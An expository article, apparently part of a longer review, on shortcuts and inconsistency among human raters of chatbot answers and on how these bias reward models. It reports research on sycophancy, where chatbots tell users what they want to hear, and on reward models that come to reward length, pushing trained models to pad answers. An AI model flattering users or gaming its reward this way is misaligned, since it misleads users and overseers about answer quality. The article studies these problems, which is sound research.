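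The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer.

| Version | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

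Crowd workers found fewer errors than the researchers in every version, and the gap was widest for assertive outputs. The workers' rate was about one eleventh of the researchers' for the assertive version, about a fifth for the default version, and more than half for the cautious one. Complexity did not significantly affect how many factual errors the workers reported.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers checked 300 outputs for each type of error, or about 60 per version, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs. They acknowledge that their own marks weren't strictly unbiased. They also combined the workers' marks by taking the most common answer, so an error that only one worker in four noticed would not be counted. The hidden instructions changed more than tone, since cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Concluding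 that confidence makes people less likely to report errors is therefore safer than estimating how many errors go unreported because of it.

The workers probably had too little time to check properly. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of outputs, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both outputs and look for seven kinds of error in each. Judging accuracy by tone would be an obvious way to finish on time.

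Workers may not realise they are taking a shortcut. To test attention, Hosking and colleagues mixed in outputs that answered a different prompt. Workers rated these lower than the other output in the pair over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in the misplaced outputs, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. They seem to have relied on their overall impression of an output instead of checking its facts separately.

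The effect of tone on overall preferences is less clear. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may be more confident, or raters may see confidence in answers they already like. In a separate analysis of 900 outputs, refusing to answer reduced overall scores the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Raters may care little about accuracy, or they may not have noticed the errors. It is unclear which from this analysis, because other crowd workers marked the errors, and such workers miss many of them.

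Raters' scores may depend partly on whether they notice errors. People who had just searched for errors gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. The search may have revealed problems they would otherwise have missed, or it may have led them to think the researchers cared about errors. An experiment that gives raters the facts would have the same ambiguity, because raters could also take the facts as a hint about what to value. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by supplying facts about both answers, including some that don't affect which is better.

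### Agreement with the user

If raters reward agreement, they could be one cause of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features. They then used the results to predict which answer the human rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

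The researchers then tested people directly with 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, one answer corrected it with an explanation, and the other convincingly agreed with it. Five crowd workers chose between the two answers. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

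These raters had little reason to feel flattered, because someone else had supposedly written the prompt, although some may have shared the misconception. The researchers also blocked access to the internet and other fact-checking tools. A rater may therefore have chosen wrongly because she didn't know the truth and had to go by which answer was more persuasive, not because she liked agreement or was avoiding work. The researchers had also made the test hard by generating 4,096 agreeable answers to each prompt and keeping the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. Letting the same raters use the internet, and then giving them the facts, would show how many errors came from lack of access and how many from lack of effort.

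People often have good reason to prefer answers that agree with the user, because the user is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by having a language model judge both the user's claim and how far each answer supported it. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points.

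| User's claim | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement that could do harm was clearest on Chatbot Arena, a public site like Compar:IA. Voters there had usually asked the question themselves, so an answer that sided with the user in a quarrel sided with the person judging it. This looks more like a real liking for agreement than a failure to check, since few moral disputes can be settled by looking up a fact. Anthropic's crowd workers chose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries and took part in a project on diverse values. These differences among raters may explain the results,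 but so may differences in the datasets' prompts and answers.

If people relied on agreement mainly to save effort, we might expect them to do so less when a claim had serious consequences. In Anthropic's data, the margin fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes ones, but on Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. The rise is another reason to think the public voters liked being agreed with, though high-stakes claims may differ from low-stakes ones in other ways.

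### Position on the screen

Few people would like an answer better because it is on the left, so a preference for one side is probably a shortcut or an effect of reading order. Krosnick's account of satisficing suggests that raters might take the first answer if nothing seems wrong with it.

Raters don't seem to rely much on the order of the answers. On Compar:IA, the first chatbot won 49.94% of the votes. De Langis and colleagues placed the answers at random and found no significant preference for either position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, with the order randomised, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time.

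An even split between left and right can still hide careless raters. The totals balance if half of them always click left and half always click right, or if they all click at random. A better test is to repeat a comparison with the answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of chatbots in many languages, did this for 10% of its comparisons and found that people's verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time.

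That result limits how common careless clicking could have been. A rater who always clicks the same side reverses her verdict every time the answers switch sides, so such raters made at most one comparison in ten, and that many only if everyone else was perfectly consistent. A rater who picks at random reverses her verdict half the time, so random choices could account for at most one comparison in five. But a rater who always picks the longer answer would go undetected, because she would never reverse a verdict.

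In professional annotations that Nvidia bought from Scale AI, the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5% (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers suggest that later answers may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Showing the same pairs in reverse order would separate these explanations.

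### Ties and middle ratings

Raters can also save effort by not choosing between the answers, either calling them equal or giving both a 3 out of 5. Wang and colleagues removed the option to call answers equal for Nvidia's annotators, to discourage noncommittal ratings and make people look more closely at small differences. Annotators could still say that neither answer was valid. The researchers didn't compare this with a version that allowed ties, so their data don't show whether it worked.

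The same annotators had also rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. When they had to choose between two answers with the same score, they still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. The equal scores don't necessarily mean that the annotators had been lazy, because a five-point scale has no room for small differences, and two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is slightly better.

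A middle value in a dataset may not be any rater's answer. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result to a whole number. If two people slightly preferred the first answer (−1 each) and one slightly preferred the second (+1), the average was −1/3, which they rounded to 0. Raters could not choose 0 themselves, but about 22% of the samples had an overall score of 0 because of averaging and rounding like this.

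Declining to choose can also be the more careful response. In the *PARIKSHA* data, when human annotators had marked both answers as containing made-up content, people picked a winner in 53% of cases and the AI judge in 87%. A rater who clicked "tie" to save time would look the same in the data as one who had read both answers and found them equally bad.

A developer could test whether raters who declare a tie really see no difference between two responses by asking them to choose one anyway. If their forced choices matched those of people who had checked the facts, the raters could tell the responses apart despite declaring a tie. If the choices were no better than chance, the raters may have seen no difference or may not have looked. Giving them more time with the same pair would help to show which.

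### Traces of low effort in written work

A click leaves very little evidence of how someone worked, but writing a question leaves much more. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to read Wikipedia passages and write difficult multiple-choice questions about them. The researchers logged time and keystrokes while the workers wrote 1,225 questions.

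The researchers looked for signs of several shortcuts:

- little time spent, or very little typing;
- the correct answer in the first position, as if the worker had written down the first thing in mind;
- an answer taken from the first or last sentence of the passage;
- similar wording from one question to the next;
- text copied from the passage.

One such question proves nothing, so the researchers averaged the signs over all of a worker's questions to get what they call a heuristic trace. They also gave workers puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Among the 49 people who took these tests, several traces correlated moderately with the scores, and a measure that combined the traces correlated most strongly. This supports the idea that the traces reflect a general habit of settling for the first thing that comes to mind. But the puzzles also require skill, so some workers may have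 lacked ability rather than willingness to make an effort.

Workers with strong traces wrote worse questions. More were invalid, and more needed only simple word-matching. Language models could more easily answer them without seeing the whole passage or even the question. Models trained on these workers' questions also did worse on questions by other people. Models trained on questions from workers chosen by the combined trace were 83.4% accurate, compared with 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from random workers. Choosing workers by how much they repeated their own wording made no such difference.

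The time workers spent and the amount they typed were only weakly related to whether their questions could be answered from incomplete information. Copying and similar habits were more closely related to it. The researchers also found no clear link between shortcuts and the length of a passage, the number of names in it, or the number of questions a worker had already written. The last result is weak evidence about tiredness because they asked workers to write no more than 32 questions, far less work than a rater does in a six-week contract.

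Much of this doesn't apply to preference comparison, where the rater usually writes nothing and so can't copy sentences or reuse phrases. But it still helps to look at a rater's habits across many tasks. A rater who chooses the longer answer once may be right, but one who chooses it in nearly every pair, whatever the facts, is probably using a rule. She might still simply like long answers. It would help to give her pairs where the longer answer contains an error, and compare her choices before and after someone points it out.

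### Handing the task to a chatbot

A rater can now skip reading the answers by asking a chatbot which is better. The first evidence that crowd workers do something similar came from writing tasks. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used keystroke data and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of people who collect crowdsourced data, describes the wide availability of language models as a new challenge for studies that rely on free-text answers.

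We can't infer from that estimate how common the practice is among preference raters. Summarising takes a lot of typing, so a chatbot saves more work there than in a short comparison. However, chatbots have improved greatly since 2023, and a comparison leaves no text for a classifier to examine. A company could record when raters copy text or leave the page, but a rater could avoid this by using a second device.

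Chatbots have habits that might show up in preference data if raters rely on them. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, three AI judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. If many raters relied on such judges, they would probably agree more often and look more reliable. All three judges also favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. If a third of raters copied a judge that chose it exactly 60% of the time, and the rest had no bias, the second answer would win about 53.3% of comparisons. It won the same share of the comparisons with a winner in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and Wang and colleagues had other explanations for that, so a lean of this size wouldn't be enough to show that raters used chatbots.

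When a rater lets a chatbot choose the better response, the choice can't show whether she likes long or confident answers. She may or may not be trying to save effort. One rater may use a chatbot to finish sooner, while another may use it because she can't judge a proof or a drug interaction and has no better source. Giving both raters reliable reference material and enough paid time to read it would help distinguish them, because the second would then need the chatbot less.

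## How much do raters differ, and does inconsistency show low effort?

Two careful raters who compare the same answers about painkillers may still disagree. They may have different values, read the instructions differently or use different strategies, or one of them may have lost concentration.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Would she choose the same way again? | What might change her choice |
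|---|---|---|---|
| Values | One rater wants every answer to send people to a doctor, and another finds that patronising | Usually | A change of mind |
| Reading of the criterion | One takes "helpful" to mean accurate, and another takes it to mean thorough | Usually | A clearer definition |
| Strategy | One looks up the dose, and another goes by length | Usually | Learning the right dose |
| Care | Both mean to look up the dose, but one gets distracted | Not always | More time or a break |

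Of the reasons raters differ, only a lapse in care should often make a rater contradict herself, so inconsistency can suggest low effort. But careful raters also contradict themselves when two answers are almost equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, a rater who sees a gap of 3 points between two answers would make the same choice twice about 91% of the time. With a gap of 0.2 points, she would do so about half the time, however carefully she reads.

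### How far people's views differ

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the score from 1 to 100 that it recorded.

Participants mostly agreed that AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 on average. They were much more divided over whether it should reflect their own values, rating the importance of this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among four.

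PRISM's participants wrote their own questions, so they were often judging different things. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having 100 people rate the same 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Raters who had seen more toxic content online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27%.

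Li and colleagues point out that raters' traits couldn't have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests. They also found that safety models predicted a person's ratings better when adapted to that person. Raters therefore have stable tendencies, though these could come from their values, their idea of "harm" or how they habitually use the scale.

### When there may be no preference to report

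Before asking why raters disagree, Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether their answers express preferences at all. They divide answers into four types:

- A *non-attitude* comes from someone who holds no opinion on the question but answers anyway.
- A *constructed preference* forms at the moment of asking, from whatever stands out.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from a problem with the task, such as a misunderstood scale.
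- A *genuine preference* reflects what the person values, even if her view isn't fully settled.

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The idea of constructed preferences comes from experiments in which the way a question was asked changed the answer. In one well-known result, people chose option A over option B but scored B higher when rating each on a number scale.

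Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A rater can judge the same item at different times, judge the same content in different words, see two answers in the opposite order, or judge several items that involve the same value. They link answers that change over time mainly to non-attitudes, answers that change with wording to constructed preferences, and answers that change with order to satisficing. If a rater's answers to related items conflict, she may have no position or an unsettled one.

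None of these tests can detect a rater who interprets the criterion differently than the developer intended. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all.

### Different scores for the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM by searching for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, and 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) met that definition. But in 71 of those 136 pairs, the prompts or answers weren't identical, so small differences in the text may have affected the scores.

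Of the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In the most striking case, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers selected these 44 pairs for being inconsistent, so the pairs don't show how often raters contradict themselves. To calculate a rate, we would also need the number of exact repeats that received similar scores. The 57% labelled as non-attitudes is a share of contradictions, not of all ratings. The greeting alone could account for three of the 44 pairs, since three scores can be paired in three ways.

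The labels also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classified an answer partly by whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, and they labelled all 18 pairs of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges non-attitudes. They acknowledge that these are interpretations and that others might classify borderline cases differently. A rater might find a greeting acceptable but be unsure whether that deserves 50 or 100, a problem she wouldn't have if she only had to compare two answers.

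Some of the repeated answers may have come from the same turn. After the first turn of each conversation, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. In one of the published examples, the repeated answer mentions the user's interest in investing, so it probably came from a single turn. The greeting that received three scores must have appeared in at least two turns, because each later turn showed only two answers.

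Different scores for two identical answers could be a slip if both answers were on the same screen. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. Leaving the slider untouched would be a sign of haste or confusion, but the rater might still have had an opinion.

### Was the typical PRISM rater inconsistent?

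Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of her pairs, compared with 19.9% of pairs overall. The figures could differ because a median counts every rater once, no matter how many pairs she rated. But according to an appendix, earlier drafts reported that only 26.55% of PRISM raters had any inconsistent pairs. If that figure refers to the same 683 pairs, the median rater's inconsistency rate would be 0%, not 56.4%.

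The reported average difference in scores, 23.7 points, doesn't fit the 683 pairs well either. If four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by more than 58 points on average. The 44 exact repeats, which are part of that fifth, differ by only 35.

Both figures probably come from a larger set of pairs. In a robustness check that used the same thresholds, the researchers counted 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. Most of these may be different models' answers to the same question. PRISM showed up to four answers to each opening question, and its published totals imply about 42,000 such pairs, assuming two answers in every later turn. The similar totals are circumstantial evidence, but if this explanation is right, the raters were giving different scores to different answers, as the task required. The 56% is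 therefore poor evidence that the typical rater contradicts herself.

### The same request in different words

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar requests. A rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). But the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs, so a careful rater might well score those requests differently. Those four pairs account for more than half of the 240 differences.

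The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged the two requests in each pair equivalent. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other.

| Pair the researchers judged equivalent | Average scores | Scores more than 30 points apart |
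|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the reactor, the average score fell by 15 points between versions, so the wording affected many raters in the same direction. One version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, so some raters may have seen a real difference in danger. For the app, many raters changed their scores a lot, but the changes almost cancelled out. Averaging over more raters would remove the kind of error seen for the app, but not the shift in the reactor's average.

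Large differences were much more common for the technical requests. Someone who doesn't know how a reactor works has to rely on alarming words, even if she reads both requests carefully. Lack of knowledge may therefore explain some of the inconsistency better than lack of effort.

The researchers also ran a small survey in which 15 people judged reworded items. Two of them (about 13%) gave equivalent items scores at least 15 points apart.

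### Are consistent raters more careful?

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the requests in PluriHarms into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of her scores picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means a rater scores requests on the same theme more alike than her other requests. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than raters above it, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and her average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the data more permissive, because less consistent raters judge requests less harmful.

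But a rater can have a high ratio without contradicting herself. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to include requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so requests on the same theme can deserve very different scores. A rater who reads each one closely may give a wide range of scores. Someone who gives 100 to anything that mentions children will have a very low ratio for that theme, even though she is using a crude shortcut.

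The ends of the scale could also produce part of the correlation. Suppose two people rank ten requests in the same order, but one is stricter.

| Rater | Five requests on a harmful theme | Five milder requests | Inconsistency ratio for the harmful theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.17 |
| Lenient | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 | 0.53 |

Neither has contradicted herself, and their scores have the same overall variance. The strict rater's ratio is lower only because she has run out of room at the top of the scale. On a mild theme, the lenient rater would have the lower ratio because she would run out of room at the bottom. The ratio compares each rater with her own usual spread, but this doesn't remove the problem.

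A similar caution applies to the report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

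If the test covered all 150 requests, filtering out the less consistent half changed 11.3% of verdicts. The 18.6% may be the sum of the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, or it may be 17 of about 91 requests, if the test covered only some of them.

Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. A group that gives higher scores will score some of these above 50 when another group doesn't. The changed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the stricter group was right.

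### The reply to the charge of inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against blaming inconsistent ratings on inattention. They say inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, and that it depends on the wording and the type of content.

They report no analysis to support the first part of this reply. Even if that part is right, passing an attention check doesn't rule out skimming. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, nearly all crowd workers noticed when an answer belonged to a different question, but they missed most factual errors.

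The second part doesn't rule out low effort either. A rater who skims a request and reacts to an alarming word will give different scores to different wordings of it, and those errors come from a shortcut even though they aren't random.

The researchers have better evidence that inconsistency isn't limited to certain kinds of people. Age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. Of the remaining variation, about 51% was between themes, 11% was between raters, and the rest was unexplained. Ratios also varied smoothly from person to person, without the two clusters that appeared among teachers in the graph task.

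This is a good reason not to screen raters by demographics, which would be unfair as well as ineffective. It doesn't show that raters were equally careful, because the study didn't measure effort and some themes contain a wider range of requests than others.

### Asking the same person in a different way

A better test of constructed preferences keeps the answers the same and changes only how raters are asked to judge them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later and had each talk to four models at once. Participants then ranked the four conversations and scored each from 0 to 100.

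The same model came first in both the ranking and the scores 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.57, which means that, ignoring ties, people contradicted themselves on about 21% of pairs of models within a single sitting. InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some disagreement between raters would remain even if they all had the same values.

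Participants could have contradicted themselves without being lazy, because they had to remember four conversations and small differences on a slider may not mean much. Although many individual answers changed with the method, rankings, scores and the amounts people said they would pay all put the four models in the same order overall.

People's general principles seemed more stable. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 statements about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. But people who want to save effort tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, as Krosnick noted, so this figure is probably too high. Someone can also hold the same principles for years and still be unsure which of two answers fits them better.

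In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Fifty online participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In four of each person's trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

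Some participants defended the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Other reasons participants gave still matched their original choice, so at least some people remembered what they had preferred.

Wu sees the result as a sign that people construct preferences while answering. But the explanation page showed participants only one answer, without a label, so many may have forgotten which one they had picked. Some may also have noticed the switch and decided not to object. In the questionnaire afterwards, nine people who hadn't reported any of their switches described the switch.

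Most importantly, the switch happened after the choice, so it doesn't show that the choice was careless. A person can compare two answers properly and a minute later forget which one they chose. To test the choice, Wu would have needed to show people the same pair again and see whether they chose the same answer.

### Expertise, tiredness and distress

There is little direct evidence on whether experts judge preference comparisons more consistently than crowd workers. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data 56.1% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original crowd workers 63% of the time. Both figures are low, since guessing would give 50%. They come from different samples of answers, so the gap between them may not reflect expertise.

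Agreement with crowd workers is also a poor measure of skill. An expert who looks up the drug dose in an answer will disagree with crowd workers who pick the longer answer. The factual errors that Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed are better evidence, but the workers could have missed them because they had less time, knowledge or motivation than the researchers.

Long sessions might also make raters less careful. The workers in Malaviya and colleagues' study wrote too few questions to test this.

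Raters who read violent or upsetting material all day might come to prefer gentler or more emotional answers. If raters under the same conditions changed in the same direction, adding more of them wouldn't cancel the change. Researchers have proposed this hypothesis with testable predictions and a plan for an audit, but so far without data. The audit would look for traces of the change in the language of publicly available models, but many other parts of training also affect that language. Giving raters the same pairs of answers at the beginning and end of a work shift would test the hypothesis more directly.

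### What choices alone can show

Even if a rater has a consistent strategy, it is hard to find in most released datasets. Kirk and colleagues note that these datasets mainly record which of two answers the rater chose and include little information about the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the most widely used datasets lack repeated items, reworded versions of items, and records of when people answered.

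Different groups of raters can produce the same total. Suppose 100 raters each judge one pair and 60 choose the longer answer. Everyone might lean slightly towards length, or 20 people might always choose the longer answer while the other 80 ignore length and 40 of them happen to choose it. In the second case, the 20 could be ignoring the content altogether.

Attaching an anonymous identifier to each rater would help separate these cases. Over 20 comparisons, a rater who leans slightly toward longer answers would choose the longer one about 12 times, while a rater who always goes by length would choose it all 20. The identifier still wouldn't show whether the second rater likes long answers or is saving effort.

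Raters' explanations of their choices may not be reliable. In PRISM, the reasons people gave for preferring an answer were only weakly related to the qualities they had earlier said were important. Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made. Researchers can learn more by choosing the comparisons themselves, as they did in the graph task, and putting the error in the long answer in some pairs and the short answer in others.

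## What do shortcuts do to reward models and the systems trained on them?

A developer who collects preference comparisons seldom knows which raters checked the answers, so the reward model learns from both careful choices and shortcuts. The harm depends largely on whether the raters who take shortcuts make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models on public preference datasets, sometimes after corrupting the labels on purpose, and little comes from companies' own training runs.

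### Random errors and shared ones

Take the two painkiller answers again, and call the short, correct one A and the long, wrong one B. Suppose careful raters choose A 90% of the time, and raters who go by length choose it 20% of the time. If a share p of the raters go by length, A wins this fraction of the comparisons:

0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.9 − 0.7p

If those raters choose at random instead, A wins

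0.9(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.9 − 0.4p

If response A wins a share w of its comparisons with response B, a reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 matches that share when it scores A higher than B by ln(w / (1 − w)).

| Raters who don't check | A's wins if they go by length | Reward gap | A's wins if they choose at random | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 2.20 |
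| 30% | 69% | 0.80 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 41% | −0.36 | 62% | 0.49 |

Random choices shrink the gap between the correct answer, A, and the wrong one, but A stays ahead as long as anyone is careful. If the same raters go by length instead, the gap closes when they make up 57% of raters, and above that share the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. The threshold is lower when the mistake is hard to spot. It falls to 40% if careful raters choose A only 70% of the time, and to 25% if they choose it 60% of the time.

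Collecting more comparisons reduces only the error that comes from a small sample. Suppose A is the better answer, but 60% of raters go by length, so A wins 48% of comparisons in the long run. In a sample of 100, A still comes out ahead about three times in ten, by luck. In a sample of 10,000 it almost never does, because the larger sample reflects the raters' choices more precisely, and those choices slightly favor the wrong answer. If the same 60% clicked at random, A would win 66% of comparisons in the long run, and a larger sample would make the right result more certain.

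A shared shortcut also affects pairs in which it leads to the right choice. When the correct answer is the longer one, suppose that careful raters choose it 90% of the time and those who go by length choose it 80% of the time. With p = 0.3, it wins 87% of comparisons, which gives a gap of 1.90. A simple reward model that adds q points for being correct and l points for being long can match both kinds of pair:

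q + l = 1.90 and q − l = 0.80, so q = 1.35 and l = 0.55

With random raters, both gaps are 1.27, so q = 1.27 and l = 0. Carelessness therefore weakens the reward model's preference for correct answers, while the shared shortcut also makes it reward length.

### From a biased score to a biased system

In this example, the reward model still ranks the correct answer first when 30% of raters judge by length. But training can lead the chatbot to write answers unlike any the raters saw. Suppose the reward model adds another 0.55 points for each extra page. A wrong answer with three extra pages then gains 1.65 points for length, more than the 1.35 points it loses for being wrong. If adding pages is easier for the chatbot than getting doses right, training will push it towards longer answers.

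The penalty for drifting from the starting point limits this. The best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A over B by exp(gap / k), where k is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the chatbot originally gives each answer half the time, and 70% of raters don't check. With k = 1, the trained chatbot gives each answer as often as the raters chose it, so A appears 41% of the time if those raters go by length and 62% of the time if they choose at random. With a lighter penalty of k = 0.25, the first figure falls to 19% and the second rises to 88%. Stronger optimisation largely repairs the damage from random choices but worsens the damage from a bias that most raters share.

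### Length in early reward models

Length is the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and then language models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains answers from a technical question site, with preferences based on users' votes. RLCD has no raters. A language model wrote one answer after a prompt for good output and another after a prompt for unhelpful output, and the first always counted as preferred.

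| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average output before training, in tokens (pieces of words) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average output after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers grouped outputs into narrow bands of length and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer outputs. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT outputs from before and after training were similar in length, but a run with a heavier penalty for drifting from the original model still gave only 15%.

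Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for approaching a target length. Language models trained on this formula beat the models they started from in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Those trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, so the learned reward models were hardly more useful on this test than the length formula.

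The judges in these comparisons were language models imitating human preferences, and they may also have favored long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, with answers averaging 141 tokens, while training on the length formula won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting discouraged padding with repetitive text, so the model added description instead.

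### Three causes of the same bias

These results don't show that raters took shortcuts. A reward model can come to overvalue length for at least three reasons:

- Raters choose longer answers without checking them.
- The better answers in the sample happen to be longer, so careful raters choose long answers too.
- Length is easier to learn than correctness, so the reward model relies on it more than the labels justify.

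The sample of answer pairs can mislead a reward model even if every rater is careful. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 90% of the time, and the correct answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. A reward model that uses only length will predict 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the choices. One that judges correctness perfectly will predict 90%. Learning to recognise correct answers is far harder than measuring length, and here it improves the predictions by only eight percentage points.

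RLCD helps separate the causes because no rater could have introduced its length bias. Singhal and colleagues also removed pairs from each dataset until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the reward model still predicted 61.9% of preferences, so the imbalance in the data seems to have caused most of the bias. Balancing can't show whether that imbalance arose because voters liked length or because longer answers were better. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. Neither raters nor a simple imbalance can explain this. The remaining explanations are the way the model learned or some other feature that correlates with length.

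On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but also cut accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, so the reward model had apparently learned little else. The researchers also followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models made weak predictions for most of them. Confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, including most of those that were wrong.

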